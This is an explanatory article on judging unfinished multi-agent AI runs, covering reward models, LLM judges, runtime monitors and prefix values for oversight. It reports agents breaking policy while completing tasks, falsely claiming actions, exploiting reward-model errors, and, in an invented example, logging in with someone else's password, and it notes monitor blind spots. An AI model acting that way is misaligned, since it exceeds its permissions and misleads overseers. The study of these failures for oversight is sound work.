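# Judging unfinished multi-agent runs: how reliable process verification is, and what oversight needs from it

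## Multi-agent runs and the verifiers that judge them

A multi-agent system is a group of language-model agents that work on one task, each with its own role and context (the text it works from). Companies use these systems for tasks such as searching the web and compiling reports, and a system can go wrong long before it delivers anything. Process verification means judging the intermediate steps of the work as well as the final result. Researchers developed it on mathematics problems that a single model solved alone, and it is much less clear how well it works on the unfinished output of several agents.

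### A run stopped halfway

Suppose someone asks a multi-agent system which European country installed the most solar capacity per inhabitant in 2024. A planner agent breaks the question into two look-ups and a division. A searcher finds a table of populations, then a table of solar capacity. A writer drafts the report's first paragraph, which names the winning country. A reviewer is due to read the report before it goes out, but someone halts the system before the review starts and hands the record to an overseer, who does not know how the run would have ended.

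For two small countries, the searcher mistakenly copied the total capacity ever installed instead of the capacity added in 2024, and the writer has named one of them as the winner. An overseer who spots this can be confident that a step is wrong, but it is harder to predict whether the run will fail, since the reviewer may catch the error and the writer may fix it. An overseer could also miss the error, because the plan is sensible, the two tables are tidy and the paragraph is fluent.

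Each of the four workers is an agent. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines an agent as a language model that calls tools on its own in a loop, which fits the searcher better than the writer. *MAS-ProVe* (Venkataramani, Shi and colleagues, 2026) requires only that each agent have its own context and its own goal or sub-goal, and treats each agent's output as a step. By that count the solar run has four steps so far, though the searcher's two steps may include dozens of queries and page visits.

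A run, or trajectory, is the full record of what the agents wrote and did on the task, with the results of their actions. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) writes the single-agent version as a sequence τ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_H, a_H). Each action aₜ is a stretch of text such as a reply, a code edit or a tool call, each state sₜ is the history of the interaction so far, and H is the number of steps. A prefix is the part of the run recorded before anyone knows the outcome. When there are several agents, each may have seen only part of the history. Even a complete record leaves things out, because an agent that works through tools or applications usually observes only part of the state of its environment (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*). The overseer of the solar run, for example, has the web page that the searcher read but cannot directly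 tell whether the page is right.

Venkataramani and colleagues call a multi-agent system fixed if its agents and the lines of communication between them stay the same from task to task, as when every question goes through the same sequence of planner, searcher, writer and reviewer. A person may have designed the arrangement, or an automatic search may have chosen it beforehand using a few validation problems. In an adaptive system, the arrangement can change with the query. Anthropic's research product is adaptive in this sense, because a lead agent writes a plan, creates subagents to search in parallel, reads what they return and decides whether to create more. A separate agent adds the citations at the end. Anthropic elsewhere makes a related distinction between workflows, in which code written in advance routes the models, and agents in the strict sense, which direct their own process.

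In a fixed system, every prefix ends at a known stage of a known sequence, so an overseer can compare today's capacity table with many earlier ones from the same stage. In an adaptive system, the overseer may not even be able to tell whether a run is halfway done, and two good runs on the same question can look completely different. Anthropic gives the example of one agent searching three sources while another searches ten, and concludes that checking agents against a prescribed path usually will not work.

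### Three kinds of verifier

A verifier is any model or program that scores, ranks or accepts work produced by agents. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines it as a function V(g, τ), which takes a goal and a trajectory and returns a structured score. The verifier needs the goal because the same table of populations can be useful for one question and irrelevant to another. The paper covers single agents that operate a computer, and it scores how well the agent went about the task separately from whether it met the goal.

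An outcome reward model takes the question and a finished answer, usually with the reasoning that led to it, and returns one number. Where a program can check answers, training data are easy to produce by sampling many solutions, comparing each final answer with the known one, and labelling the solution ŷ = 1 if it is correct and ŷ = 0 if it is not. Training then minimises the cross-entropy −[ŷ log r + (1 − ŷ) log(1 − r)], where r is the model's score (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*). On average, this loss is smallest when r equals the true share of correct answers among similar solutions, so the score can be read as a probability, at least on material that resembles the training data. Where no answer key exists, people compare pairs of responses and the model learns to score the preferred one higher, so its scores are meaningful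 only relative to each other.

The solar run has not yet produced a finished answer for an outcome reward model to score. The model would return a number for the opening paragraph, but it was trained on finished answers.

A process reward model scores each step τᵢ given the problem p and the earlier steps: rᵢ = R(p, τ₁, …, τᵢ). It needs step labels, which Liu and colleagues divide into two types: those that mark whether a step is correct, and those that estimate the probability of reaching a correct answer from that step. The two can disagree because a logically correct step may not raise the chance of success. The solar run shows the reverse case, a wrong step that the reviewer may still correct.

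An LLM judge is a language model that evaluates work in words and gives a verdict. The designer chooses what goes in its prompt, such as the task, some or all of the record, and perhaps a list of criteria. Many judges are general-purpose models with no special training for evaluation, while others have been trained further on examples of it. Anthropic graded finished research reports with a judge whose criteria included factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness and the quality of the sources. Its engineers tried splitting the criteria among several judges and found that a single call, which returned scores between 0 and 1 and a pass or fail, was the most consistent and the closest to human judgement. Judges can therefore return numbers too, and some process reward models now write a critique before they score, so the two kinds of verifier overlap.

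On the four recorded steps, competent verifiers might return something like the following. The figures and remarks are invented.

| Step | Process reward model: are the steps so far correct? | Process reward model: will the run succeed? | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner splits the question | 0.96 | 0.72 | "Sound plan. Both quantities are necessary." |
| Searcher returns populations | 0.94 | 0.74 | "Figures agree with the page." |
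| Searcher returns solar capacity | 0.15 | 0.47 | "Two rows look too high for a single year. Check the period." |
| Writer names the winner | 0.12 | 0.41 | "Follows from the table, but the table is doubtful." |

Both numbers fall at the third step, but by very different amounts. The first column registers a definite error. The second estimates the prefix value, which is the probability that these agents succeed if they continue from this prefix with the remaining budget. It stays close to even because a reviewer has yet to act. Only the judge's remark shows a person where to look, but it is also the hardest of the three outputs to turn into a threshold.

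### From school mathematics to agents

The contrast between supervising the process and supervising the outcome comes from work on a single model. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, a DeepMind study, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used grade-school word problems. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 model solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and all steps from the mistake onward counted as incorrect. The outcome-supervised model also got a label at every step, but that label only showed whether the final answer was correct.

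Outcome and process labels led to almost the same error rate on final answers. When each model picked the best of 96 sampled solutions, the rate was 14.8 percent with outcome labels and 14.1 percent with process labels. The type of feedback mattered more for how often faulty reasoning led to a right answer. Among solutions with correct answers from models that Uesato and colleagues reinforced directly on final answers, at least 12.4 percent contained a wrong step, compared with 3.8 percent for their best process-based method. These rates are noisy. The 12.4 percent figure falls to 2.1 percent if both raters had to see the error and rises to 22.8 percent if only one did.

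The terms have since changed meaning. The outcome-supervised model of 2022 estimated, at each intermediate step, the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, but Venkataramani and colleagues use that description for a process reward model in 2026. Anyone comparing results across these years has to check what the labels meant.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI returned to the question with harder competition-style problems, a stronger base model and far more labels (800,000, on 75,000 solutions). Their process reward model predicted the probability that each step was correct, and they scored a solution by multiplying these probabilities. Choosing solutions this way solved 78.2 percent of a 500-problem test set, clearly more than the outcome model or a majority vote did. On recent science and mathematics exams that the base model could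 not have seen, the process model reached 72.9 percent, the outcome model 63.8 and the majority vote 61.3. Because the two reward models had trained on different data, they also ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, using the large process model in place of human labellers, and process supervision again did better.

Two of their choices suit mathematics better than they suit the solar run. They label steps only up to the first incorrect one, because they treat finding a solution's first mistake and deciding whether the solution is correct as the same task. These tasks differ in a system with a reviewer, who may catch the mistake later. They also score a solution by multiplying its step probabilities, so the score shrinks with length, and twenty steps at 0.97 each give 0.54. This does little harm when ranking solutions of similar length to the same problem, but it would make a long,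 healthy run look almost as likely to fail as to succeed.

Human labels were the bottleneck, so *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) and similar work replaced the annotators with sampling. This method restarts the model from a given step many times and counts how often it still reaches the known answer. The resulting label estimates the chance of success from that point rather than whether the step is correct.

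Researchers have also applied the idea outside mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a process reward model for systems that look up information, where each step must follow logically and be supported by the retrieved passages. The searcher's error in the solar run is a failure of support, since the arithmetic is correct but the table does not contain what the question asked for. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single action is not clear-cut for agents that act, so researchers have estimated it from eventual outcomes. The paper favors replacing the learned scorer, where possible, with a programmed check on what each step declares it will produce. A check that the capacity column refers to 2024 would have stopped the solar run at step three, if someone had thought to declare the year.

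### What a verdict is for

A person could check the solar report in ten minutes, but people can't check every report from a system that spawns ten searchers per question and answers thousands of questions a day. Anthropic says its multi-agent systems use about fifteen times as many tokens as a chat. Yang and colleagues write that checking also gets harder as tasks approach expert level, and that evaluators may themselves need a model's help to find the errors.

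Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check themselves. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the goal as reliable supervision, in the form of labels, reward signals or critiques, that stays effective as models pass broadly human-level performance. It proposes studying this with people who know less than the model, and having experts check the result only at the end. The first trial used existing answer keys instead of experts. On two tasks made up of hard multiple-choice questions, people who could question an unreliable chat assistant scored about 10 points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they had unaided. The results cover eight participants, after the team excluded two who did too well unaided to count as non-experts. The results are encouraging,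 but the questions were short and had known answers, so the trial was very different from judging an unfinished run by several agents.

A verdict on a partial run can serve oversight or performance in three ways. The first is to choose among candidate next steps. The system drafts several, the verifier ranks them, and work continues from the best. Only the order matters, so a verifier can score three hopeless drafts at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and still meet the procedure's requirements. In an early test, though, final-answer error rose by 1 to 2 percent when Uesato and colleagues picked the best candidate after each step instead of the best full solution.

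The verdict can also serve as a training signal that rewards good steps so that the agents produce more of them. The verifier's errors matter much more here, because training finds and reinforces whatever scores well, including steps that the verifier wrongly scores highly. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models optimised directly against a process reward model can exploit its systematic errors without reasoning any better. Liu and colleagues likewise find the case for process rewards over outcome rewards weaker in reinforcement learning than in choosing among samples.

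Finally, the verdict can warn an overseer. There is usually one run and nothing to rank it against, so the score must be interpretable on its own, because a person or a rule has to decide whether a value such as 0.41 is low enough to interrupt the run. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, separates checks before, during and after execution. Checks on the full trace after the task has ended are useful for audits and learning, but they cannot prevent harm while the system runs. Checks during execution can stop an action, though they cannot cover actions the system has not yet generated.

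Warnings can also go to the agent itself. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a single coding agent submits claims to a verifier as it works and receives refutations and counterexamples before it finishes. Compared with working alone, the agent gained 16 and lost 6 of 87 command-line tasks, gained 11 and lost 3 of 50 security tasks, and gained 3 of 12 research-level mathematics problems without losing any. The losses deserve as much attention as the gains because interrupting a run in response to a verifier's warning risks spoiling one that would have succeeded.

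Most available verifiers come from work on single models. Venkataramani and colleagues used several of them to steer multi-agent systems and found no consistent improvement, so an overseer who stops the solar run at step four still lacks a verdict reliable enough to act on.

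## What a verdict on an unfinished run can mean

A score of 0.41 on the solar run could mean that the writer's paragraph is probably wrong, that the run will probably fail, or that some agent has probably done something its instructions forbid. An overseer might ask for a correction in the first case, wait for the reviewer in the second, and stop the system in the third. Work on verifiers often uses one number for more than one of these meanings, so an overseer needs to know what a score means before asking how accurate it is.

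### Three questions behind one score

The solar run contains no forbidden act so far, so here is an invented one. The instructions forbid agents from logging in with another person's password. The statistics office's population table requires a login, and the searcher logs in with a password that somebody left in a shared folder. Everything else happens as before.

| Step | Is this step correct? | Will the run succeed? | Has any agent broken a rule? |
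|---|---|---|---|
| Planner splits the question | Yes | Probably | No |
| Searcher logs in with someone else's password and copies the populations | Yes, the figures match the page | Slightly more likely than before | Yes |
| Searcher copies total capacity for two countries | No | Less likely, but the reviewer may catch it | Yes, at the previous step |
| Writer names the winner | It follows from the table | Slightly less likely again | Yes, two steps ago |

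A verifier that checks correctness and one that forecasts success would both accept the login, even though it is the step an overseer most needs to know about. They would reject the capacity table, which is wrong but breaks no further rule.

Even "is this step correct?" has two readings for the writer's step, because the inference is valid but starts from a bad table. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same ambiguity in solutions by a single model. A valid step after an earlier mistake should get 1 from a model that scores the step alone, but 0 from V*, which is the chance of a right answer if an ideal solver took over. An ideal solver here is one that succeeds from any logically valid state. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by labelling prefixes instead of steps. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer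 prefix also counts as erroneous, so the writer gets a low score for the searcher's mistake.

Neither convention suits a system with a reviewer. Prefix labels stay "wrong" from the third step onward, even after a repair. If the ideal solver may also go back and revise, the solver would repair almost anything, so V* would stay near 1 whatever the searcher did.

Process reward models still differ in which of the two kinds of step label they follow. The model in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) judges whether a step is correct, while the one in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) estimates the chance of a correct final answer. For agents, *AgentPRM* (2025) also uses expected future success, combined with a measure of progress between steps, because what matters about an agent's decision is whether it brings the goal closer. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*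 (2026) takes a score that behaves like a forecast of success and uses its change across a step to classify that step as correct or wrong. Conversely, according to Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues in *E-valuator* (2026), people who use verifiers typically read the scores as a proxy for the probability of success, even though some of the models were trained to label steps as correct or incorrect.

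In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained models on labels from three sources, and which model did best depended on the task. Some labels came from continuations (fresh completions of a run restarted from a given prefix), and others came from an LLM judge or from people who marked whether each step was correct. The first task was finding the first wrong step in a solution, with a score that combined accuracy on faulty and faultless solutions. The model trained on human labels scored 56.5, the one trained on the judge's labels 46.5, and the one trained on continuations 40.1, although the human labels covered less than a third as many solutions. At choosing the best of eight answers, the order reversed, with continuations at 65.9 percent, the judge at 65.3 and people at 64.9.

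The differences in the second test are too small to show much, and simple majority voting beat all three. The 16-point gap in the first test is stronger evidence. When the team kept only solutions where the judge and the continuations located the error at the same step, about 40 percent of the data remained. Some of the disagreement must come from noise in both methods, but Zhang and colleagues also attribute it partly to the two kinds of label meaning different things.

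Agents can complete a task while breaking its rules, though the evidence for this comes from single agents. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined runs on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles a simulated customer's airline booking or retail order under a written policy. A GPT-5 judge received the policy, the expected solution and the whole transcript, and looked for violations such as disallowed actions, invented policies and false claims to have done something. Depending on the model and the domain, the judge found at least one violation in 27 to 78 percent of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded in 68 percent of runs and Kimi-K2-Thinking in 61 percent. When only successes without a violation were counted, Mistral fell to 16 percent and Kimi to 27 percent, so Kimi ranked higher.

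Not all of these violations would alarm an overseer. Two of the six criteria cover whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and answered every question, and the method treats all violations as equally serious. Cao and colleagues reread all 131 flagged airline runs and confirmed about 94 to 95 percent of them. That check does not measure violations the judge missed in other runs, so the true share could be higher. Even the lower figure, 27 percent, is far too high to use a forecast of success as a check on conduct.

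### What a prefix can settle

Runtime verification means checking a program's execution against a formal rule. Researchers in this field faced the problem of unfinished runs long before language-model agents existed. They often state rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for how events may follow one another in time. The logic describes infinite executions, but a monitor can observe only a finite beginning. Some earlier proposals counted a rule as satisfied as long as nothing had yet gone wrong, while stricter ones did so only if the observed beginning already proved it.

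In 2006, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Monitoring of real-time properties*, argued that any scheme with only two answers misleads in some cases, and they added a third. For a prefix u and a rule φ, the verdict is

- true, if every possible continuation of u satisfies φ;
- false, if no possible continuation of u satisfies φ;
- inconclusive, written "?", if some continuations satisfy φ and others do not.

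A prefix with the verdict false is called a bad prefix, and one with the verdict true is called a good prefix. Bauer and his co-authors credit these terms to Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi. Any extension of a bad prefix is also bad, so the monitor can stop once it reports false. No correct monitor could report false earlier, because this one does so at the first step after which no continuation can satisfy the rule.

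Rules differ in which verdicts they allow. The rules below are invented, but their logical forms are standard.

| Rule | Can a prefix prove it broken? | Can a prefix prove it satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| No agent ever logs in with another person's password | Yes | No |
| The system eventually delivers a correct report | No | Yes |
| No agent publishes until the reviewer approves | Yes | Yes |
| Every query from the reviewer eventually gets a reply | No | No |

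The password rule is a safety property, which means that every run that breaks it has a bad prefix. In the invented version of the solar run, the second step completes that prefix, and no later apology or correction can undo the violation. Delivery of a correct report is a co-safety property, which means that every run that satisfies it has a good prefix. The prefix can confirm success once the report arrives, but it cannot prove failure while the system can still continue. The verdict on the solar report at step four is therefore inconclusive, no matter how bad the capacity table looks.

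An unfinished run can show for certain that the publishing rule has been kept or that it has been broken. The rule has the same form as an example in Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2007), where a program must not start parallel threads before it has finished initialising. No finite record can settle the rule about replies, because a new query can always arrive and a late reply can always follow. Bauer and colleagues call a prefix from which no verdict can ever follow an ugly prefix. A monitor that reaches one may as well stop too, though it has no verdict to report.

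Agent runs, however, end. If the system must deliver a correct report within 50 steps, a failure to do so becomes certain by step 50, or earlier if an agent does something irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of the data that the report needs. Apart from such cases, whether the system will succeed stays formally undecided for most of the run.

An overseer who sees only "?" doesn't know how long to wait. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) adds the minimum time before a conclusive verdict is possible, and studies whether one is possible within a given number of steps. For the solar run, "no verdict before the reviewer's turn" would be much more useful than "inconclusive". However, the paper proves that no algorithm can answer the question about steps for every nondeterministic timed automaton (a state machine with clocks), though one exists for a deterministic class. An adaptive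 system that writes its own plan provides no such automaton to analyse.

This assumes that the monitor knows which events occurred. A program can find a login in an activity log, but deciding whether an agent misstated a policy requires a judge to interpret the transcript, and judges make mistakes. In a multi-agent system, the monitor may also know that two agents exchanged a message without having observed the message correctly. *Mind the Gap!* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2022) deals with this by estimating the probability that the system has reached a given state. The answer to the question about rules can therefore also be a probability, but it concerns past events, so someone with the missing log could settle it now. No log can show whether the reviewer will catch the searcher's error, because that hasn't happened yet.

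### Prefix value, drops and the point of no return

A run that needs only a final signature and a run in which every agent has misunderstood the task both get the verdict "?". The prefix value tells them apart. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define it for single coding agents as

V(hₜ) = Pr[Y = 1 | hₜ, π, budget B − t].

Here hₜ is the history after t steps, π is the agent, B is the total number of steps allowed, and Y is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. At the start, V(h₀) equals p(x), the agent's success rate on task x. When the run ends after T steps, V(h_T) equals Y. For a multi-agent system, π has to stand for the whole team, including its roles, tools and lines of communication.

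A bad prefix for success has V = 0, but a prefix with V near zero is not necessarily bad in the logical sense. The three-valued verdict depends only on which continuations are possible, while V also depends on how likely these agents are to produce each one. If a more careful reviewer replaces the current one, V rises at every step before the review, even though the record is unchanged. Shen and colleagues ran two agents on the same 150 software tasks with the same tools and step limit. The larger model succeeded in 68 percent of its runs and the smaller one in 34 percent, so the average V(h₀) was twice as high for the larger model before either agent had acted.

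The value of a prefix also depends on the remaining budget. In the solar run, the prefix is worth more if enough steps remain for a second round of review. Shen and colleagues tested how much of a fall in V came from the shrinking budget. They took ten failed runs of the larger model and restarted the agent from points along each, with all 100 steps available again. The largest drop in V moved by more than three steps in four of those runs. For the smaller model, which often ran out of steps, the drop moved later in all ten runs. A verifier that estimates V therefore needs the remaining budget as an input, and a score learned from one team may be wrong for another.

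The drop at step t is Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ). Adding the drops over a whole run gives

[V(h₀) − V(h₁)] + [V(h₁) − V(h₂)] + … + [V(h_T₋₁) − V(h_T)] = V(h₀) − V(h_T) = p(x) − Y,

because every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. On a failed run Y = 0, so the drops sum to the initial success rate. Dividing each drop by p(x) gives that step's share of the loss, and the shares sum to one. (If the agents never solve the task, p(x) is zero and there is no loss to divide.)

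In a hypothetical run with made-up values, a planner, an analyst, a programmer and a tester have five steps to repair a software bug.

| t | What happens | V(hₜ) | Drop | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The team receives the task | 0.70 | – | – |
| 1 | Planner divides the work | 0.68 | 0.02 | 3% |
| 2 | Analyst blames the wrong module | 0.20 | 0.48 | 69% |
| 3 | Programmer rewrites that module | 0.18 | 0.02 | 3% |
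| 4 | Tester shows that the bug remains and points to the right module | 0.45 | −0.27 | −39% |
| 5 | Programmer submits a new repair, which fails the final tests | 0 | 0.45 | 64% |
| | Total | | 0.70 | 100% |

The negative drop at step 4 is a partial recovery. By then the team had lost 0.52 of its initial 0.70, and the tester regained 0.27. The losing steps add up to 139 percent of the net loss, and the recovery offsets the extra 39 percent.

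A drop in V compares what happened with what these agents do on average from the same position, so it does not measure correctness. The programmer's work at step 3 is useless, but it lowers V by only 0.02 because the analyst's diagnosis had already made useless work likely. The drop of 0.45 at step 5 need not involve any unusual blunder. These agents succeed from h₄ in 45 percent of continuations. The last step raises V by 0.55 when they succeed and lowers it by 0.45 when they fail, so the average change is 0.45 × 0.55 − 0.55 × 0.45 = 0. The average change is also zero at every other step. If an agent almost always misreads a certain file, V is already low before the agent opens it and hardly changes when the misreading happens. It is therefore risky to equate the largest drop with the decisive error, and measuring a single curve also requires hundreds of continuations.

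The point of no return is the earliest step from which V stays below a small stated threshold. Shen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.15 and require a 95 percent upper confidence bound on V to stay at or below it, so that a few unlucky samples are not taken as proof that a run has passed that point. By that threshold, the invented run reaches its point of no return only when it ends. Raising the threshold to 0.25 doesn't change this, because V is below 0.25 at steps 2 and 3 but rises above it again at step 4.

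An overseer at step 3 could not have known this, because the definition depends on the rest of the run. Even an overseer who knew V exactly could only have put an upper bound on the chance of recovery. Let r be the probability that V rises from 0.18 to at least 0.45 at some later step. Runs that reach 0.45 succeed at least 45 percent of the time, so they contribute at least 0.45r to the overall success probability of 0.18. Therefore r is at most 0.18/0.45, or 40 percent. Whether to restart at such a point also depends on the value of a fresh start.

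### How well any forecaster can do

Suppose a forecaster knows V exactly, sees the prefix at step 4 and must predict whether the run will succeed. Since V = 0.45, predicting failure is right 55 percent of the time and predicting success 45 percent. Choosing between them at random gives an accuracy between those two figures, so no forecaster who sees only the prefix can expect to be right more than 55 percent of the time.

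Giving a probability instead of a yes or no does not remove the limit. If the forecaster reports a probability q, the expected squared error is

V(1 − q)² + (1 − V)q² = V(1 − V) + (q − V)².

The second term disappears when q = V, but the first remains whatever the forecaster does. At V = 0.45, the first term is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. A forecaster who knows nothing and always answers 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25, so knowing V exactly reduces the error by only 0.0025. At step 3, where V = 0.18, the best attainable accuracy is 82 percent and the smallest expected error is 0.1476. An accuracy of 60 percent could therefore come from an excellent verifier tested on prefixes that were close to evenly balanced, or from a poor one tested on prefixes that were nearly settled.

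Only the term (q − V)² measures the verifier's own error. If the true chance of success at step 4 is 0.45, a verifier that reports 0.80 has an expected squared error of 0.37, compared with 0.2475 for one that reports 0.45. A single outcome cannot show which verifier was right. In the 45 percent of continuations that succeed, the mistaken 0.80 has a smaller squared error (0.04) than the correct 0.45 (0.3025). Telling them apart requires many continuations from the same prefix, or many runs with similar scores.

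Sadhuka and colleagues point out that if a verifier's scores have the same distribution on successful and unsuccessful runs, no test based on those scores can beat random guessing. This can happen even when the prefix contains plenty of evidence about the outcome.

The limit applies only to a forecaster that has just the prefix. Checking the searcher's web page or letting a copy of the team run ahead adds evidence that the prefix lacks. A verifier may also see less than the full prefix. Suppose two situations are equally common and look the same in the part of the record that the verifier receives. In one, the reviewer already holds the correct table and V is 0.90. In the other, the reviewer has lost it and V is 0. The best forecast is again 0.45, with the same 55 percent accuracy and the same expected error of 0.2475. This time, only 0.045 of that error comes from uncertainty that would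 remain if the verifier saw the full prefix. The other 0.2025 comes from the missing part of the record, and a verifier that could read the reviewer's context would be right 95 percent of the time.

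## What several agents add to the difficulty

A single agent usually leaves a record with one order of events and one context, so a verifier that reads up to step t has seen the information the agent was working from. With several agents, the verifier may not be able to read every agent's context. Agents can also work at the same time, and they can repair or worsen each other's mistakes. Steps that are acceptable individually can also be wrong in combination.

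### Parallel work has no single order

In the solar run, each agent waited for the one before it. Suppose instead that the writer asks two searchers for the two tables at once, and that each agent timestamps its log entries using its own machine's clock. The capacity searcher's clock runs five seconds fast.

| Agent | Event | True time | Time in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | Requests both tables | 10:00:01 | 10:00:01 |
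| Population searcher | Receives the request | 10:00:02 | 10:00:02 |
| Capacity searcher | Receives the request | 10:00:02 | 10:00:07 |
| Population searcher | Sends its table | 10:00:04 | 10:00:04 |
| Writer | Receives the population table | 10:00:05 | 10:00:05 |
| Capacity searcher | Sends its table | 10:00:07 | 10:00:12 |
| Writer | Receives the capacity table | 10:00:08 | 10:00:08 |
| Writer | Names the winner | 10:00:09 | 10:00:09 |

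An overseer halts the system and collects every log entry stamped 10:00:10 or earlier. These entries show the writer receiving the capacity table and naming a winner, but include no record of anyone sending the table. A verifier could easily conclude that the writer invented the figures. Perfect clocks would not rule out such a gap in the record, because a slow connection can also deliver one agent's log entries late.

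In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined a relation between events, "happened before", that does not depend on clocks. Event e happened before event f, written e → f, if

- the same agent performed e and later f;
- e is the sending of a message and f is its receipt; or
- a chain of such links leads from e to f.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. The population searcher sending its table and the capacity searcher receiving the request are concurrent, so which came first makes no difference to the run. The "happened before" relation is a partial order, meaning that it orders only some pairs of events.

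A cut takes some number of events from the start of each agent's log. In distributed computing, a cut is consistent if, for every event it includes, it also includes every event that causally precedes it. The cut at 10:00:10 is inconsistent because it includes the receipt of the capacity table but not its sending. The overseer can make it consistent by adding the sending, or by removing both the receipt and the paragraph that depends on it.

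A consistent cut may still contain a message that one agent has sent and another has not yet received. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or organisations, each in its own sealed computing environment. Lead agents routinely submitted the final product before the agents they had contacted replied, and did so more often in larger teams. The messaging software gave them no way to tell a reply still on its way from a deadlock. An overseer who finds an unanswered request in the log has the same difficulty.

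Parallel work also makes "the prefix after four steps" ambiguous. If two searchers perform three steps each and exchange no messages, their steps can be merged into one sequence in 20 ways. Each searcher may have completed zero to three steps, so the run has 16 consistent cuts (possible partial states), three of which contain exactly four steps. A single sequence of six steps has only seven prefixes. A verifier that reads a merged log gets one of the 20 sequences, and it should give the same score for all of them. Whether language-model verifiers do so is an empirical question, and the concern here comes from distributed-systems theory rather than from measurements of their scores.

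### Events and contexts the verifier cannot see

Missing events are harder for an overseer to correct for than a fast clock that has been noticed. Ancona and colleagues use the term "observation gap" for cases where a monitor detects that an event has occurred but cannot identify it. Their monitor works from a protocol that lists which events may follow which, with a probability for each. It keeps a set of possible states, each consisting of a position in the protocol, the events assumed so far and the probability of having reached that position. At a gap, the monitor follows every move the protocol allows and multiplies the probabilities. It later discards the states that do not fit new observations.

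Their example is a planetary rover. The rover receives a command and dispatches it to an instrument. In 7 percent of cases the command then gets lost and the rover goes on to the next one. In the other 93 percent the instrument executes it, with success 97 percent of the time and failure 3 percent. Suppose the monitor observes a command, then a dispatch, then a gap. The unseen event was

- a new command, with probability 0.07;
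- a success, with probability 0.93 × 0.97 = 0.9021; or
- a failure, with probability 0.93 × 0.03 = 0.0279.

If the monitor then observes another dispatch, the gap must have hidden a command, because only a command can come directly before a dispatch. If it observes a command instead, the gap hid a success or a failure, and the probability that it hid a success is 0.9021/0.93, or 97 percent.

The method needs a known protocol with known probabilities. Ancona and colleagues don't specify where these come from, though the earlier work they build on learned them from complete records. A fixed team of planner, searcher, writer and reviewer might provide something similar for the order of its messages, but an adaptive system would not. In either case, the protocol gives little information about whether a message's content is right.

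A companion paper, *Exploiting Probabilistic Trace Expressions for Decentralized Runtime Verification with Gaps* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2022), divides the work among several monitors, each of which follows some of the agents. When one monitor rules out an explanation for a gap, it notifies the others. This requires each gap to stand for exactly one event and all the monitors to register the gap at the same moment, so clock problems come back. The paper calls that requirement a serious limitation.

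An even more troubling limitation for an overseer is that the monitor fills gaps only with events the protocol allows. Ancona and colleagues give the example of an endless protocol that permits only event a. If the unseen event was a forbidden b and every later event is a, the monitor never detects the violation. Similarly, if the searcher logged in with somebody else's password during a gap, such a monitor would fill the gap with a permitted event.

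With language-model agents, the monitor may not even know that there is a gap. One lead agent that Shekkizhar and colleagues observed was working on an antitrust case. It reported that it had not reviewed an expert's report because nobody had provided it. Another agent in the directory had the report, but the lead agent had never contacted that agent. Someone who reads only the messages cannot tell this mistake from a deliberate lie, and needs the logs of each agent's environment to find out what was available. A missing log entry can also make an honest claim look fabricated.

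Other agents in the team are unlikely to expose such a claim. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent refetched a document or repeated a query to check another agent's factual claim. The agents ran on 2026 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated tagging found most of the failures and people checked the consequential ones, so the study is good evidence that these failures occur. It does not establish how often they occur elsewhere, and the researchers did not test how much a verifier improves when it can read the private contexts.

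### Later agents repair, hide or amplify an error

Even when the record is complete and correctly ordered, a step's effect depends on the agents that act after it. *MarsRL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for mathematics problems in which a solver writes a solution, a verifier (here one of the agents) writes a bug report, and a corrector writes a revised solution. Suppose the first solution is correct, the verifier wrongly reports an error in it, and the revised solution is correct anyway. If training rewards the whole run according to the final answer, the false bug report earns the same credit as the two correct solutions.

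The proposed remedy rewards each agent separately. The solver and the corrector each earn a reward if their own solution matches the reference answer. The verifier earns one if it judges the solution correctly, whatever happens next. Under this rule, b counts as a failure even though the run succeeds. The rule also rightly rewards the verifier for an accurate bug report when the corrector fails to make the repair.

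Training with these rewards raised the system's accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 85.6 to 93.3 percent. The argument that a single shared reward misplaces credit is sound by itself, but *MarsRL* does not compare these rewards with a shared one, so it does not measure how much the misplaced credit matters in practice. These rewards also need a reference answer, which an overseer of a live run does not have.

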